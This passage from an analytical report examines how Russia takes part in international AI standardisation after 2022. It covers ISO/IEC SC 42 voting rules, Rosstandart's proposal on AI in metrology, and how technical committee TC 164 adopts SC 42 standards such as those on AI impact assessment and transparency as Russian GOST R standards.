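Russia also has venues where the European suspension matters less, such as EASC, which continued to meet after the invasion. In June 2022, seven EASC member states, including Russia, held a working session on whether to publish or withdraw unpublished interstate standards, according to the Russian Standardization Institute's *FSBI “RST” took part in the EASC working session* (2022).

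ITC 566 is responsible for interstate standards on AI. Garbuk heads both ITC 566 and TC 164, so it should be easy to bring a Russian text to the interstate committee. It is unclear how much ITC 566 has produced or how active its other members are.

The other BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, can also help Russia by voting for its proposals in ISO. In Abu Dhabi, the Russian delegation held separate talks with the Indian and Chinese standards bodies. India was considering using Russian standards directly in some sectors, according to the Russian Standardization Institute's *Development of international cooperation during the ISO General Assembly* (2022).

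Rosstandart sought that support in 2026 for a standard on using AI in metrology. The two press reports of the proposal differ. *Росстандарт предложил создать международный стандарт ИИ-технологий в метрологии* (Poloskova, 2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, first calls the standard "interstate", the term for EASC's documents, but its headline and Shalaev's own words refer to an international standard. Shalaev said that BRICS countries were interested in supporting it.

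*Росстандарт выступил с инициативой по ИИ в метрологии*, by the news agency Prime (2026), calls the standard international throughout. Rosstandart told the agency that it had presented the idea to an ISO subcommittee in May and to the heads of the BRICS standards bodies in July, and that ISO was now considering it. The word "interstate" therefore looks like a slip. Prime does not name the subcommittee. It could be SC 42, which advises other committees on applications of AI, or one that deals with measurement.

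Besides a two-thirds majority, the proposal needs at least five of the P-members voting in favour to provide experts, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members, as Ohde explains. BRICS countries could provide these experts if enough of them belong to the committee. Abstentions do not count, so a modest number of supporters might be enough if few members vote against it. The restrictions Saruhashi described apply to committee managers, chairs and convenors, so they would not prevent a Russian from leading the project. In August, Rosstandart expected the result of the vote by the end of 2026.

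## How SC 42 documents become Russian national standards

As a mirror committee, TC 164 also turns SC 42's finished documents into Russian national standards (GOST R) or preliminary national standards (PNST), and it has continued to do so since 2022. On 1 May 2026, Russian versions of two SC 42 standards from 2025 took effect, one on assessing the impact of AI systems and the other on transparency.

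### Identical, modified and non-equivalent standards

ISO/IEC Guide 21-1, the two organisations' guide to national adoption, classifies national standards by how closely they follow the original:

- An identical standard keeps the technical content, structure and wording of the original, apart from small editorial changes. A faithful translation counts as identical.
- A modified standard contains technical changes, but it marks and explains them so that a reader can compare the two texts.
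- A non-equivalent standard contains changes that it does not mark, or keeps only a small part of the original. The guide does not count this as adoption.

A company that meets a Russian standard identical to an SC 42 document also meets the SC 42 document. If the Russian standard is modified, the company has to check the listed differences. If it is non-equivalent, the company can assume very little about whether it meets the original.

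The British Standards Institute's *Information technology* (2025) labels the British edition of the transparency standard identical to ISO/IEC 12792:2025. In Russia, a standard's number usually shows whether it is identical to the international original or modified. An identical standard keeps the international number, as in GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. A modified one gets a new Russian number, and its full designation adds the original's number in brackets. For example, Rosstandart's catalogue lists the AI terminology standard as GOST R 71476-2024 (ISO/IEC 22989:2022).

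### From the choice of a document to the date of effect

The main rules are in Federal Law No. 162-FZ, the 2015 law on standardisation. With the ministry's and Rosstandart's own procedures, they produce the following sequence:

1. Rosstandart decides whether the economy needs a national standard based on a particular international one. The project then goes into the national standardisation programme.
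2. A developer, usually a university or institute, translates the text and makes any changes.
3. The public can comment on the draft. One notice announces that drafting has begun and another that public discussion has ended, under a ministry order described in Gostinfo's *Draft national standard* (2016).
4. The technical committee reviews the draft and submits it to Rosstandart.
5. Rosstandart approves the standard, sets the date on which it takes effect and arranges publication.

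The programme can set the type of adoption long before the text is ready. Rosstandart's *Выдержка из Программы национальной стандартизации (ПНС) на 2024 год* (2023), an extract covering a different committee, marks a project on country codes as "modified (ISO 3166-1: 2020)". It lists another project, on bibliometric indicators, as having no analogues, and that project was to take 17 months from first draft to approval.

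In an example of the fourth step reported by Yakov Shpunt of ComNews, TC 164 sent two final drafts on cognitive technologies to its members for expert review, with a deadline of 11 May. Drafting has taken place in a state online system called Beresta since November 2017, according to Gostinfo.

A standard that is "in effect" is available for use, but the law makes following it voluntary, with exceptions in areas such as defence orders, state secrets and nuclear safety. A PNST is also temporary and is meant to gather experience that may lead to a full standard.

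### GOST R 72514-2026, on impact assessment

ISO and IEC published the original, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025), on 28 May 2025. The Institute of the Information Society translated it and TC 164 submitted it, according to the institute's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published*. Yuri Hohlov chairs both the institute and TC 164's data subcommittee, so the developer and the reviewing committee were not entirely separate.

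The standard is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It gives guidance on how and when to assess a system's effects on individuals and social groups, and how to document the results. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI, for instance, would have to consider how a wrong ranking affects the applicants, as well as its own legal and financial risk. ISO (2025) recommends repeating the assessment throughout the system's life, from design to monitoring after release, and updating it as needed. The appendices contain a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an assessment template.

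The assessment is meant to fit into an organisation's existing procedures for managing AI and its risks. The Russian text differs from the original in Appendix A, which explains how to use the standard with GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, the Russian edition of the management system standard. But Appendix B still refers to ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management.

The Russian standard took effect just over 11 months after the international standard was published. Japan took almost 15 months to adopt the same text. The Japanese edition, JSA's *情報技術－人工知能（AI）－AI システム インパクトアセスメント* (2026), is dated 20 August 2026.

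### GOST R 72515-2026, on transparency

The second adoption was faster. ISO and IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) on 11 November 2025, and the Russian version took effect 171 days later. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS*, the university and the institute translated the standard, and TC 164 again submitted it.

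Transparency here means that the people concerned can get adequate information about a system. The standard sorts that information into four groups: the context of use, the system as a whole, the model inside it and the datasets. An organisation works out who needs information and why, then uses the taxonomy to choose and describe the relevant items. For example, a customer may want to know whether a system suits their situation, while an auditor needs evidence that it meets particular requirements.

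The taxonomy gives these people a shared vocabulary but does not specify how much a company must disclose. According to the institute, one aim is to provide a basis for transparency standards for particular technologies, industries and regions.

Less than six months is very little time for translation, public comment, committee review and approval, so the translators probably started from a draft. The final draft of the transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792, was available on 19 May 2025, almost six months before publication. A final draft of the impact assessment standard, ISO/IEC 42005, is dated 26 January 2025, so its translators could also have started early. Serbia adopted the transparency standard one day before the Russian version took effect, according to ISS's *Information technology* (2026), but the Serbian edition is in English, so it needed no translation.

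### The forewords and ISO's permission

The institute describes both Russian standards as based on the developers' "own Russian translation" of the original. This is a stock phrase in Russian forewords, also found in GOST R 7.0.99-2018, which adapts an ISO standard on abstracts. The phrase identifies the translator but does not show whether the translation changed anything.

The foreword to a Russian standard normally also gives its degree of correspondence to the international standard, but the institute's announcements do not include this for either standard. Both are probably modified adoptions, though this is unconfirmed. They have new Russian numbers instead of ISO/IEC ones, and the reference to GOST R ISO/IEC 42001 is a change one would expect in a modified text.

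It is also unconfirmed whether ISO and the IEC specifically approved the translations. The copyright notices in ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 12792 prohibit reproducing the text without prior written permission, unless otherwise specified or required to implement the standard. The exception for implementation seems meant for users, such as a company that copies the assessment template, and is a weak basis for publishing a whole translation.

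Russia's continued membership in ISO and the IEC is a better explanation. Both organizations normally allow their national members to adopt their standards, so Rosstandart probably did not need separate permission for each text. Shalaev's 2022 statement about full access to the standards is consistent with this, but access to a text is not the same as the right to publish a translation.

### The seminar on international regulation

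TC 164 follows drafts through its Scientific Seminar on International Regulation of Artificial Intelligence. Khramtsovsky reported on ISO/IEC 5259-1, the data quality standard, at the seminar's fourth meeting on 26 June 2024. Hohlov also gave an overview of standards on data for AI, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS experts took part in the meeting of the Scientific Seminar*.

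Khramtsovsky covered the progress of the international text, which was still in development, and the plan to adopt it as a modified GOST R standard. The participants in the meeting also concluded that Russia should write its own national standard to supplement the 5259 series.

Rosstandart's *Искусственный интеллект. Качество данных для аналитики и машинного обучения. Часть 1* (2024) lists Moscow State University and the institute as the developers of GOST R 71484.1-2024. The order adopting the standard is dated 28 October 2024, four months after the seminar, and the standard took effect on 1 January 2025.

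Russia sometimes adopts a text before it is final. The preliminary standard PNST 836-2023, which Rosstandart published in December 2023, is based on a draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety. The final report came out in 2024. Preliminary standards suit drafts because they expire, but anyone who applies one may be following wording that SC 42 later changed.

Harmonisation was still on TC 164's agenda in December 2025, when Hohlov spoke about it at the committee's section of a Moscow conference, according to the Institute of the Information Society.

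### Adopted texts and standards written in Russia

As of 19 March 2024, the date of the latest available total, Russia had 43 GOST R standards and 33 PNSTs on AI, according to Moscow State University. SC 42 had published 25 standards by then. Even if Russia had adopted all 25, about two-thirds of the 76 Russian documents would not have come from published SC 42 standards, though a few of those came from SC 42 drafts.

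The March 2024 figures do not separate adopted from Russian-written standards. The best available breakdown covers the 46 federally funded drafts of 2022. According to the Institute of the Information Society, these were the 22 standards for measuring quality, 17 original texts and seven texts based on international standards. The total number of standards was 68 at the end of 2022, eight fewer than in March 2024. This small increase may not reflect the pace of work, because PNSTs expire and the two counts may not cover the same documents.

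In Rosstandart's catalogue, the entries for GOST R 71539-2024, GOST R 71540-2024 and GOST R 71484.3-2024 each list an SC 42 document as a source, while those for GOST R 71752-2024 and GOST R 71737-2024 list none.

| Russian standard | Subject | SC 42 source |
|---|---|---|
| GOST R 71476-2024 | Concepts and terminology | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 |
| GOST R 71539-2024 | Life cycle processes | ISO/IEC 5338:2023 |
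| GOST R 71540-2024 | Knowledge engineering | ISO/IEC 5392:2024 |
| GOST R 71484.1-2024 | Data quality terminology | ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024 |
| GOST R 71484.3-2024 | Data quality management | ISO/IEC 5259-3:2024 |
| PNST 836-2023 | Functional safety | Draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| GOST R 71752-2024 | Terms of reference for ordering AI systems | None |
| GOST R 71737-2024 | Risk management for medical AI | None |

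In this small sample, the adopted texts cover general subjects, and the Russian ones cover a particular sector or the relationship between customer and supplier. The March 2024 figures fit this pattern, with 11 standards on clinical medicine, 10 on education, 8 on transport and 7 on remote sensing of the Earth. More sector standards have followed. Normservis' *GOST*, a sales catalogue, lists a standard dated 1 January 2026 that covers AI for managing the progress of master's students and includes a test procedure. www1.ru's *AI in a Child's Hands* (2026) reports that Rosstandart approved a standard for AI toys in June 2026 and said it had no international counterpart.

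The Russian-written standards still depend on international work. The standard on medical risk cites the Russian editions of ISO's standards on medical devices, and the standard on terms of reference cites adopted SC 42 texts. The adopted terminology standard matters most here, because other Russian standards refer to it for their basic concepts.

### Adoption and influence

The adoptions are good evidence that Russia still uses SC 42's documents. The two 2026 standards are based on texts that ISO and IEC published more than three years after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russian organisations translated those texts quickly. Use of the standards is voluntary, so adoption alone does not show how many companies apply them.

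Adoption is much weaker evidence of influence, because a country needs only the finished text and the right to use it. The speed of the translations suggests that the translators had early access to drafts, but observing members also receive drafts. Modified adoption also lets Russia make changes in its national standards that it could not make, or did not try to make, in SC 42.

According to the Institute of the Information Society's summary of TC 164's 2022 report, Russian experts helped develop 23 draft international standards in SC 42. They came from the institute, Volgograd State University, Moscow State University, the St. Petersburg university LETI and the Institute of Philosophy and Law in the Urals. The Institute of the Information Society and Volgograd State University later translated the transparency standard, so some of their staff may already have known the text from its drafts.

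The summary does not name the 23 drafts or describe what the experts did. SC 42's business plan that year listed editors for only 29 projects, so 23 drafts would have been a large part of the committee's programme. Such a high number is more consistent with the experts commenting on drafts as they arrived than with their writing large parts of them.
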